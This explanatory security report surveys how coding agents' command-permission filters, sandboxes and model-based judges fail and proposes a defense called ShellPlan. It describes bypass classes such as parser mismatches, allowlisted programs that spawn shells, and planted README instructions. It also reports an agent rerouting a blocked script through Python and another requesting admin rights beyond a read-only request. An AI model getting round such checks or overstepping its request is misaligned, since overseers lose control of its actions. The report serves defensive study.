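At the program boundary, the checker and Bash both parse the command correctly, and the program is on the allowlist, but the program can do more than its usual job. Some programs for inspecting text accept an argument that names a file to write. Others have an option that starts another program, or change their behavior when a setting appears before the command.

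The study includes 55 cases of this kind, built entirely from allowlisted programs. Continue allowed 9 of them, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six agents between 39 and 47. In 18 of the cases, the permitted program started another program, which makes the allowlist much less effective. In a live test of Codex, an allowed text tool started a shell, which then ran a program that the rules explicitly forbade.

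These gaps are hard to close one at a time. Mistral Vibe's developers had written checks for 15 individual programs, but 20 of the 55 cases still got through. Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also failed to guard against output redirection, in which the shell itself writes a program's output to a file.

A sandbox stops confining a command when approving the command also turns the sandbox off. This can happen in Codex when a developer starts it in its read-only sandbox and adds allow rules for a few inspection programs. If every part of a command matches one of these rules, Codex runs the command without the sandbox. Without the rules, the sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 program-behavior cases. With them, 39 of the 55 cases matched and ran outside the sandbox, so adding the rules made the developer less safe.

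*ParseGap* classifies this as a defect in Codex. A sandbox can make up for the filter's mistakes only if the filter's decision doesn't turn the sandbox off.

When Codex started in an untrusted project, its own Git status check also ran, outside the sandbox, a program named in the project's settings. The model had not yet proposed a command for the filter to check, so no permission rule could have stopped the program.

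### Seventeen causes

The study merged variants of the same flaw and arrived at 17 root causes:

| Type of cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker parses the text differently from Bash | 7 |
| Arguments, environment settings or redirections have effects that the checker doesn't examine | 5 |
| An allow rule overrides a required prompt | 1 |
| Approval turns off the sandbox | 1 |
| A classifier labels harmful commands as safe | 1 |
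| An unattended mode permits commands by default | 2 |

The two permissive defaults are choices by the vendors, so *ParseGap* counts 15 defects in enforcement.

In Qwen Code, an allow rule can override a prompt. The checker correctly detects a command nested inside another and returns "ask". A later step that looks for matching rules preserves a "deny" from the checker but not an "ask", so an allow rule for the outer command turns the prompt into an approval. *ParseGap* attributes much of Qwen Code's poor results to this step. As with the weakened denials in Claude Code, one part of the filter replaces a cautious result from another.

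Codex uses the faulty classifier to recognize dangerous commands that no rule covers. The classifier labelled 954 of 968 adversarial commands as safe. The consequences were limited because the sandbox that Codex uses when it may edit a project blocked every attempt by these commands to change files outside the project, and also protected Git's own records. The sandbox did not protect ordinary project files, since the agent is meant to edit them in that mode.

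### Better parsers, same programs

The agents differ greatly in how well they handle the shell's grammar, but much less in how well they handle the programs it starts. The table gives the share of forbidden commands each checker allowed under the read-only policy. The first set of commands combines features of shell grammar, the second tests program behavior, and the third replays attacks from published security advisories.

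| Agent | Grammar combinations (405) | Program behavior (55) | Published attacks (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 74.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 74.5% | 30.3% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 74.5% | 30.3% |
| Continue | 3.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 70.9% | 21.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 36.4% | 12.1% |

Roo Code splits text into words and rewrites parts of it, and Cline relies largely on text patterns. Both allowed about half of the grammar combinations. The five agents at the bottom of the table build a full syntax tree and allowed at most 4% of them. Qwen Code also builds a tree, but this helps little when a later rule overrides the result.

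Agents with good parsers still did poorly on program behavior. Codex allowed 3.0% of the grammar combinations but 70.9% of the program-behavior cases, and Gemini CLI and OpenCode show nearly the same contrast. Replacing a crude parser with a proper one is clearly worthwhile, but it fixes only the grammar boundary.

Both agents allowed more of the 968 adversarial commands under a policy that relied on deny rules than under the read-only policy. The share rose from 0.9% to 7.4% for Mistral Vibe and from 43.3% to 87.0% for Qwen Code. Some of the additional commands may have been legitimate under the looser policy, because they were chosen for breaking the read-only one. Still, the increase fits Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for granting permission explicitly over listing exclusions.

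### Live trials

*ParseGap* ran the eight agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, because a gap in a checker does little harm unless a model sends a command that exploits it. Seven of the agents had rules or modes that should have blocked the tested effects. In trials with those seven, the forbidden effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the OpenAI model and 24 of 33 with the DeepSeek model.

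The filters were working during these trials. In all 56 control runs, harmless commands went through and plainly forbidden ones did not.

Ten of the 66 trials ended without a forbidden effect. In six, the DeepSeek model never made the tool call. In two, it added something to the command, and Mistral Vibe held the altered version for approval. In the other two, Qwen Code's check on file edits blocked the same command, once for each model. The model's inaction thus prevented more violations than the filters did, but developers can't rely on it as they would on a rule the software enforces.

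These fractions show that the flaws have real effects in finished products. They don't show how often the filters fail, because the test commands were ones expected to get past each checker, and the models were told directly to run them. A few trials came closer to a real attack by placing the instructions in a project's README file. In those trials, OpenCode produced the forbidden effect in 4 of 4 runs with the OpenAI model and 2 of 4 with the DeepSeek model. Roo Code did so in 5 of 5 and 1 of 5, respectively.

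Another 13 trials per model used modes that permit the tested actions by default. The effects occurred in all 13 trials with the OpenAI model and in 10 with the DeepSeek model. This group includes Continue, which allows shell commands by default when it runs without an interactive session. Its checker has the best record on program behavior, but the checker's strictness doesn't protect those runs.

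### Disclosure and repairs

The researchers privately reported the new defects to the active vendors and the maintainers of tree-sitter-bash on November 22, 2026. A 90-day embargo runs until February 20, 2027, and the published paper leaves out the exact inputs that trigger unpatched flaws.

No public reports of patches for these flaws were apparent in early December. That is only weak evidence that the flaws remain, because vendors sometimes patch a flaw well before they disclose it. Roo Code and Continue are unlikely to be patched, because both projects had closed before the report went out and their maintainers received only a courtesy notice.

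### The public record

*ParseGap* counts 171 public advisories, from July 2025 to October 2026, about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, account for 58, or three to four a month. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Of these, 77 (16.4%) involve the part that decides which commands may run. Only the connections between OpenClaw's components (121) and the handling of incoming messages (119) had more. Some of these advisories are also in *ParseGap*'s count, so adding the two counts would include them twice.

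Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 77 to the single assumption that software can tell what a command is from its text alone. The assumption failed when attackers continued a command on another line, abbreviated an option, set an environment variable, or used a program that bundles many tools under one name. These methods change how a command is written, and they work even when the command is short.

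The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January, and a coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories. A product with few advisories may have a better filter or fewer people testing it.

A filter that passes one set of tests can fail another. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), Adversa, the firm that found Claude Code's fifty-command limit, bypassed the filters of ten agents with five classes of attack. The eleventh, Continue, blocked everything Adversa tried. A few months later, the different tests in *ParseGap* got past Continue's checker in 9 of the 55 program-behavior cases and 2 of the 33 replays.

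In October 2026, advisories appeared for two more filters that parse commands differently from Bash. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German-language article, reports that Mistral Vibe's parser missed a command hidden in a variable's value. Roo Code removed part of the text before comparing it with the allowlist, so it approved a different command from the one Bash would run. Both flaws received a severity score of 8.8 (high).

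Mistral had released the fix, version 2.25.4, on September 12, about a month before the advisory. *ParseGap* tested a later version, 3.1.4, and found the tree-sitter defect there, so the fix had left another misreading in place. Roo Code's flaw affects every version up to the last one, 3.54.0. The project's maintainers archived it on May 16, and KIberblick advises users to switch to another agent because Roo Code still installs and runs but will get no security updates.

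### Short commands fail too

Input complexity explains only some of these failures. It fits many of the parser flaws and Claude Code's cap on the number of commands, but not a command in *ParseGap* that has three words, no quotation marks and no nesting. Every checker parsed that command just as Bash did, but six of the eight allowed it to write a file outside the project.

In such a case, the complexity lies in the program that the command starts. Each program has its own syntax for options and arguments, which it interprets after the shell has processed the text. *ParseGap* audited 1,213 options across twenty programs, or about 61 per program. A rule that checks only the program's name approves every option, including any that write files or start other programs.

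An early prototype of ShellPlan, the defense that *ParseGap* proposes, allowed 32 of the 55 program-behavior cases because it had no description of what each program's arguments do.

An experiment with another command checker points the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combined several kinds of analysis and then removed them one at a time to see how many of 220 dangerous commands the checker still caught:

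| Analysis in use | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| All | 75.9% |
| Without the shell's syntax and structure | 73.2% |
| Without the known attack patterns | 60.9% |
| Without the files and folders affected | 52.7% |
| Without what each program does | 42.3% |

Removing the analysis of syntax lowered performance by less than three percentage points, whereas removing the knowledge of programs lowered it by more than 33. Most of these commands came from published collections of attack techniques, so few were written to confuse a parser. Syntax analysis would probably matter more against an adversary who was trying to do so.

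Denylists also have to account for the same variety of programs. Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists with 13,332 rules. Of the lists targeting a given file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one command that performs it, depending on the operation.

### Does the risk rise with length or nesting?

No published study appears to break down permission failures by command length or nesting depth. *ParseGap* reports results by test set, product and cause. Liu and colleagues group disguised commands by the technique used. The claim that risk rises steadily as commands get longer or more deeply nested is therefore based on theory and individual cases, such as the limit of fifty, rather than on a measured trend.

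Commands for a remote machine or a container often pass through a second shell, which interprets the text again. The closest experiment, *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of this extra layer of parsing. Language models wrote commands for 56 tasks in which quotation marks and other special characters had to survive intact. The experiment ran each command directly, then ran the same text through one more shell without adjusting it. In eight model configurations, the share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points.

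The models could often adapt when they knew about the additional shell. When Li and colleagues told them about it in a separate test, six of the eight configurations recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points, and the other two recovered nothing.

*QuoteBench* measures whether commands work, so a failed task is not a failed permission check. But it shows that the same text can have a different effect when a second shell parses it. *QuoteBench* also ran ShellCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, on the models' commands. ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the second shell, since each was well formed on its own. A permission filter that doesn't account for the second shell has the same limitation.

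The experiment can't show how risk grows with depth, because it compares only one additional layer with none. The tasks were also deliberately hazardous, and the added shell lacked the escaping that a careful developer would include. With correct escaping, the loss disappeared.

### Failures in ordinary work

*ParseGap* includes a set of 316 benign commands that are not read-only, so a checker applying the read-only policy should not have approved them. Codex and Mistral Vibe each allowed 2, Roo Code 12, Continue 18, Gemini CLI 39, OpenCode 48 and Qwen Code 53. Cline allowed 219, but its standard check did not apply the same policy.

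Codex's error rate depends heavily on which commands are tested. It should not have approved any of the commands in either set, but it allowed 0.6% of these benign commands and 70.9% of the program-behavior cases, which were built to find failures. Developers therefore can't use the 70.9% figure to estimate how often Codex will make this mistake on an ordinary day, or the 0.6% figure to predict how it will perform against someone who knows its weaknesses.

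The other result comes from 60 recorded agent runs on real software projects, containing 1,457 shell commands. The study compared the commands each checker would have approved as read-only with what those commands did. Codex would have approved 342, of which 9 changed something. The figures were 9 of 353 for Roo Code, 9 of 350 for Gemini CLI, and 5 of 185 for Continue. OpenCode did worse, with 74 of 542, mostly because it approved commands that wrote text into a file.

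Most of the errors outside OpenCode were minor. Five of Codex's nine errors fell under the study's exceptions for routine housekeeping, such as Git refreshing its index. The other four edited a file in place, which an explicit deny rule would have stopped. The agents were supposed to edit code, so these commands broke the study's read-only policy without harming the projects.

These numbers are the share of *approved* commands that broke the policy, whereas the earlier percentages from the attack sets are the share of *policy-breaking* commands that a checker approved. The first figure can be low simply because agents rarely propose anything forbidden, and it would rise if more commands came from an attacker, even if the filter stayed the same. Estimating the danger to users would also require knowing how often real agents encounter hostile instructions, which the *ParseGap* trials were not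 designed to measure.

Filters can also stop many attacks that are not tailored to a parser flaw. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents legitimate coding tasks in projects that contained misleading instructions, then ran them with and without particular protections. Command denylists reduced successful attack effects from 100 of 240 (41.7%) to 3 of 240 (1.3%) across four agents, and allowlists reduced them from 98.1% to 50.0% across six agents. All the agents used the same model, so the results may not carry over to other models.

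Allowlists helped some agents much more than others, which the average doesn't show. In Claude Code, successful attack effects fell from 60 of 60 to 14 of 60. In gptme, an open-source agent, they fell only from 60 to 57.

One run with Qwen Code produced a program-behavior failure, although nobody had planned it around a flaw in the filter. The project's instructions falsely presented an unauthorized script as a required test, and the filter blocked it. After finishing the legitimate tests, the agent ran the same script through Python, which was on the allowlist. The agent completed its assigned task, and every attack effect in that run succeeded. In another run, it completed the task without the script. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors test every alternative route to a protected operation, because a rule that blocks one route may leave others open.

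## Do language models used as judges handle long inputs better?

A language model can judge a command that a rule-based filter can't parse, and it can take the user's request into account. But every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. Studies of guard models, which are models trained to flag dangerous text, also show that most of them miss far more of it in long inputs than in short ones.

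### What the judge sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge, a classifier that decides whether to allow or block a tool call. Most calls never reach it, because Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without review. For other calls, such as most shell commands and web requests, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also receives a description of the services the user trusts and instructions that include more than twenty default rules about what to block.

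Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from the transcript its classifier reads, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, which is where hostile instructions usually enter.

The user's messages let the classifier compare an action with the request behind it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The same command would have been fine if the user had explicitly asked for those remote branches to be deleted, but a deny rule would treat both cases the same. Auto mode should block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

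A judge can also catch harm that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an agent given a request for read-only billing access tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and that the classifier detected the mismatch.

If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script's contents, because they appear in the earlier tool call. It can't do this for a script that was already in the project, because Claude Code strips out the contents of files the agent reads.

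### Two stages and two kinds of error

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. Claude Code runs any call that passes this stage. If the first stage flags a call, the second examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions (false positives) and how often it allowed dangerous ones (false negatives):

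| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse, so it reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Here it removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks but also let through roughly one in ten of the dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped.

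The 17% figure is uncertain because the test set was small. If it represents 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Better parsing wouldn't fix this, because the classifier had interpreted the command correctly.

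An outside stress test by Ji and colleagues found much higher error rates. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Some actions never reached the classifier, but even among the dangerous actions that did, the classifier missed 70.3%.

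The two sets of results are hard to compare because Ji and colleagues focused on ambiguous requests, where consent is hardest to judge, and used another model to label the actions, with some human checking. Neither test measures the error rate for ordinary work, but the stress test shows that the 17% figure doesn't apply to every kind of request.

People caught fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in a study that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for most plans.

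### Judging a command without seeing what it runs

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of approval system on coding tasks. One benchmark, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a request can leak a credential, delete data or cause other harm. Another, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of those 102 tasks is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

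| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |

Auto mode was barely better on SABER than CARE, the command checker by Liu and colleagues, and only somewhat better on the hidden harms. The comparison isn't exact, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and CARE ran in a simpler agent. Wu and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so the figures don't measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models.

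Giving a judge more of the conversation helped only partly. When Wu and colleagues gave their judge just the command, 44.1% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and the judge blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. With the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the twins. The extra text made the judge stricter but no better at telling the two groups apart, because the difference was in a file it wasn't given.

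When the judge received only the command and a short record of what that command did in an isolated trial run, harm fell to 1.0%, and the judge blocked none of the twins. Adding the full conversation raised harm to 7.8%, so on these tasks the right evidence helped the judge more than a longer input did.

Anthropic found something similar when it tested what to include in auto mode's transcript. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the classifier follows a brief record more easily and is less swayed by how the agent describes its actions. Leaving out the agent's messages, the tool output and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

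### How accuracy changes with length

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the effect of length directly. They placed short passages, some dangerous and some safe, inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness. The table shows the share of dangerous inputs that five of the models caught:

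| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

On average, the 13 models caught 76.0% of the dangerous inputs at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest, counting the stricter setting for models that had two. Their average accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed. Long inputs therefore mostly pushed the models toward answering "safe", which lets dangerous text through.

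Length alone explains only part of this drop. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the dangerous passage in a control experiment, the share caught fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. The larger problem was dilution, meaning that the dangerous passage made up less and less of the text.

Six of the models showed internal signs of dilution. A language model gives each part of a text a weight, called attention, that affects how much that part contributes to the result. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention on the dangerous passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Removing all the filler raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the important part remains.

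The same six models also did worse on longer inputs when the filler was program code, catching 83.7% of the dangerous passages at the shortest length and 49.0% at the longest. Code filler is closer to a coding agent's input, but the dangerous passages still came from tests of harmful content, such as requests for dangerous instructions. The study didn't measure how well the models judge shell commands.

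Some guards also gave unusable answers when inputs were long. At the longest input length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs didn't follow the required format. Claude Code and Codex both treat this kind of failure as a refusal.

In Anthropic's study, by contrast, auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. The human testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode has an easier task in one respect, because Claude Code tells the classifier which action to judge, whereas the guards in *LongGuard* had to find the dangerous passage themselves. Anthropic measured session length by the number of earlier prompts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the classifier is when a transcript nearly fills its context window.

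### Cutting the input or splitting it

Some systems cut off inputs that are too long for the judge. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a guard that compares each input with 100 stored examples, half acceptable and half not. One of the guard's two components reads only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In one test, the guard had to check whether a document supported an answer. The document came first, so the cutoff removed the question and answer from more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from every longer input. The guard still returned a score for these inputs, although the answer it was supposed to check was missing. Even when the whole input fit, it did little better than chance on this task.

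The same component still worked fairly well on harmful prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, because the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text. Truncation is much more dangerous for a shell command, where a single forbidden part can come at the end.

The guard's other component processed the whole input but also did worse on longer inputs. Ronchetti scored it on how well it ranked bad inputs above acceptable ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On harmful prompts, its average score fell from 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for those over 1,000. Adding longer stored examples and scoring the text at several points raised the score for the over-1,000-token inputs to 0.828.

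Splitting the input can undo much of the dilution. Chen and colleagues divided long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, had the guard judge each piece, and treated the whole text as dangerous if the guard flagged any piece. They scored six guards on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Without splitting, the average score on their main benchmark fell from 82.7 on the shortest inputs to 40.2 on the longest. With splitting, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. The benefit varied by model, and PolyGuard gained nothing on average across five benchmarks.

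Splitting an input into more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. An input of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of each other, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, of harmless inputs that long. Chen and colleagues limited false alarms by choosing the piece size based on the input's length, and by not splitting where it didn't help.

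Splitting a long input into pieces works better for finding harmful passages than for deciding permissions. If the user's instruction is in one piece and the agent's command is in another, a judge that processes each piece separately can't determine whether the user authorized the command.

### Delay and cost

Each request Claude Code sends to its classifier includes part of the transcript and the proposed action, and Claude Code waits for the answer before running the action. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the judge took a median of 3.3 seconds per command when given only text, and 11.4 seconds or more for one command in twenty. Checking a command against a list of rules is far faster.

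The amount of text to process can also grow much faster than the session. If each action adds 200 tokens to the transcript and the judge rereads the whole transcript each time, it processes about 1 million tokens in total over 100 checks and about 4 million over 200. Reusing earlier computation, as Anthropic does between the classifier's two stages, reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't enlarge the context window.

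### When the conversation no longer fits

A conversation can become too long for the judge to process. The way Claude Code handles this changed several times in 2026.

Claude Code could once show a permission prompt if the transcript was too long to check when the agent tried to start another agent. Anthropic listed that prompt as a bug and fixed it in version 2.1.108, released on April 14. For other actions, a prompt was the documented behavior in interactive sessions. According to the May version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, unattended runs stopped because the transcript would only keep growing and a retry couldn't succeed.

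By November, the outcome depended on where the check ran. When Claude Code sends its own request to the classifier and can't shorten the conversation, an interactive session still prompts the user, according to Anthropic. An unattended run now refuses the action and continues. When Anthropic's server runs the check as part of the session, Claude Code denies any action that gets no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without one.

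On November 6, Anthropic also removed a fallback for users who had turned off telemetry or feature flags. If the server can't check a call in those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call instead of sending it to the built-in classifier. Users can restore the old behavior with a setting, and the change doesn't apply to Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry.

None of these documented outcomes lets an unchecked action run automatically. Claude Code applies the user's deny rules before it shows a prompt, so the prompt doesn't weaken them. But the person may approve something the classifier would have blocked. The prompt also appears late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's study were least careful, although someone using auto mode would have answered fewer prompts by then.

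Shortening a conversation can cause a permission filter to fail without triggering an error. Claude Code shortens conversations through compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code to a remote repository, but only because it rereads that message at each check. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message. The classifier would then apply its default, which allows most pushes to the project's own repository. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code stores separately from the conversation.

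## Which designs stop complexity from turning into permission?

A deny rule can stay in force through a long conversation and still fail if the filter misinterprets the command, can't determine what it means, or stops checking before it reaches the forbidden part. Repairs range from adding one line to a settings file to replacing the shell. The small repairs work only when the software detects that a check has failed. Misinterpreting a command produces no error, so preventing it takes a larger change.

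### Giving a failed check a result

Claude Code's users can add their own checks as hooks, which are usually scripts that inspect a proposed tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic, if a hook crashes, times out or has the wrong path in the settings, Claude Code by default usually continues as if the hook didn't exist. A developer who mistypes the path therefore has a policy check that never runs, and sees only an error notice. A hook that does run can still fail to block an action if it returns the wrong exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the action, but code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, normally doesn't.

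On October 8, 2026, Anthropic added a setting called `onFailure`, which can make Claude Code block the action when a hook fails. It covers hooks that run a command or contact a web address. A hook fails if it can't start, times out, gets an error from the web address, or returns output that Claude Code can't parse. It also fails if it exits with an unexpected code, even if it printed an approval first. On November 3, Anthropic extended the setting to callbacks, the functions that developers supply when they build Claude Code into another program. Users have to turn the setting on; otherwise, a broken hook still fails open.

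Since October 14, Claude Code has refused an action that a plugin hook (a hook that comes with an add-on) could block if it can't pass the action to the hook or get the answer back. This doesn't require a setting. The same release limited the values these hooks return to 28,000 levels of nesting, and anything deeper now produces an error that includes the limit.

Another new setting, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, released on November 6, denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person, and the agent continues its turn. With this setting on, commands that Claude Code can't parse or that exceed its length limit should be denied. If a deny has weakened into an ask, as happened with the cap of fifty commands, the setting turns it back into a deny.

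These settings prevent exhaustion failures wherever the software detects that it has hit a limit. They also help when a filter detects that it can't interpret a command. They don't help when the filter misreads a command, because the check still finishes and returns an answer. On the day it introduced `onFailure`, Anthropic fixed a related fault in which some hooks that use a language model as the judge had allowed actions they were supposed to block. A failure setting would not have caught this fault, because the hooks ran and returned a verdict.

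### Accepting less of the shell

A filter can also avoid difficult commands by approving only a small subset of the shell's language and escalating everything else. The plain chains of commands that Codex splits are one such subset. They have no nesting, so a filter can split them in one pass with fixed memory and needs no depth limit.

Claude Code asks for approval in several cases where a command's text alone doesn't determine what will happen. According to Anthropic, Manual mode allows an unquoted file-name pattern in a read-only command if none of the program's options can write files or start other programs. With a program such as `sort`, which has such options, the same pattern leads to a prompt, because the shell might expand it into the name of a file that looks like an option. Claude Code also prompts when a command changes where the shell searches for programs, or when it moves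 to another directory and then runs Git, since the new directory may contain scripts that Git would start.

Allowing only a small subset of shell syntax prevents many of the failures in which the filter can't determine what a command means, at least for what the shell itself does. It also makes misreading less likely, because there are fewer constructs that the filter and the shell could interpret differently. But the filter still has to identify correctly which commands are in the subset. *ParseGap* found a tree-sitter defect that made two commands look like one plain command, which a small subset would allow.

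A small subset also doesn't stop permitted programs from running with harmful options, and Codex approved most such commands in *ParseGap*. After approval, the original text still goes to a shell, which parses it again.

### Running the plan that the filter checked

ShellPlan, the defense proposed in *ParseGap*, removes that second parse. It turns the command into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then starts the programs itself.

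Suppose an agent proposes `wc -l src/*.py | sort -n`, a harmless command that counts the lines in each Python file in a folder and sorts the results by number. ShellPlan first compiles the text into a typed plan, in which every piece has a labelled role. This plan has two commands joined by a pipe. The first has the program name `wc`, the option `-l` and a word marked as a file-name pattern. The second has the program name `sort` and the option `-n`. Program names must be literal text, so a command that took its name from a variable would not compile. ShellPlan escalates anything outside its subset of Bash and gives a reason code.

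Next, ShellPlan checks each command in the plan, including any nested inside another. The program must be one the policy allows, which excludes shells and other interpreters. Its arguments must then fit a positive specification, which lists the permitted options, which of them take a value, and how many file names may follow. Both `-l` and `-n` only affect what the programs print. `sort` also has options that write a file or start another program, but its specification leaves them out, so a command that used one would fail this check.

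The check also covers variable assignments and redirections. A command may set only the variables for language, time zone and display. Under a read-only policy, it may redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it, and may redirect input only from `/dev/null` or from files in the project. The example sets no variables and redirects nothing, so it passes.

ShellPlan then expands `src/*.py` into the names of the matching files. Expansion can add arguments that weren't visible in the text, so ShellPlan checks the completed list against the specification again. It also confirms that `wc` and `sort` are programs stored outside the project, where the agent's adversary can't have replaced them. Finally, it starts each program with `execve`, an operating-system call that takes a program and a finished list of arguments. The user gets the sorted counts without a shell receiving the text.

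Some programs need more than a list of options. A repository's settings can make Git start other programs, so ShellPlan first reads those settings with fixed, read-only queries. It runs Git only if every local setting is on an allowlist, and it applies the same test to repositories nested inside the project. For `sed`, a text editor whose scripts form a small language, ShellPlan has `sed` check the script in a restricted mode, then runs it in that mode. The checker and the program therefore use the same parser, as in a restricted shell.

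The specifications cover about twenty programs. They list what is allowed, as Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, so an option missing from a specification leads to an escalation. Mistral Vibe's checks look for dangerous arguments instead, so a dangerous argument missing from the checks gets through.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

*ParseGap* proves two theorems about ShellPlan. Under the first, called single interpretation, none of a command's programs start and none of its redirections open a file if ShellPlan can't compile the command or the policy doesn't permit the plan. In those cases, only ShellPlan's own read-only queries may run. If the policy permits the plan, every process ShellPlan starts directly is one of those queries or a command from the plan that has passed the checks at run time. No part of the original text goes to a shell.

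The proof is by induction on the structure of the plan. ShellPlan starts a command's program in only one place in its code, after the checks. A plan can contain other plans for nested commands, each strictly smaller than the plan around it. If the claim holds for all smaller plans, it also holds for the larger one, so it holds for plans of any depth.

The second theorem, effect containment, limits what programs do after they start, provided every program in the plan has a specification. Every process is then a command in the plan, one of ShellPlan's queries, or a helper that trusted configuration starts. The theorem doesn't limit what those helpers write, but the other processes can write only to permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and the index that Git refreshes during some read-only commands.

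This theorem assumes that the adversary controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project, so the programs and settings elsewhere on the computer are trustworthy. It also assumes that each program behaves as its specification describes. The researchers couldn't prove this mathematically for `sort` or Git, so they tested it. In the final version of their audit of program options, they found no disagreement about whether the next word belongs to the option, down from nine cases in the first round. They also ran nine Git subcommands with each of the 85 allowlisted repository settings, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

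The tests make the second assumption credible for the program versions the researchers used. If a later version adds or changes an option, the specification would need to be rechecked. The first theorem doesn't depend on either assumption, but on its own it guarantees only that the program that starts is the one ShellPlan checked.

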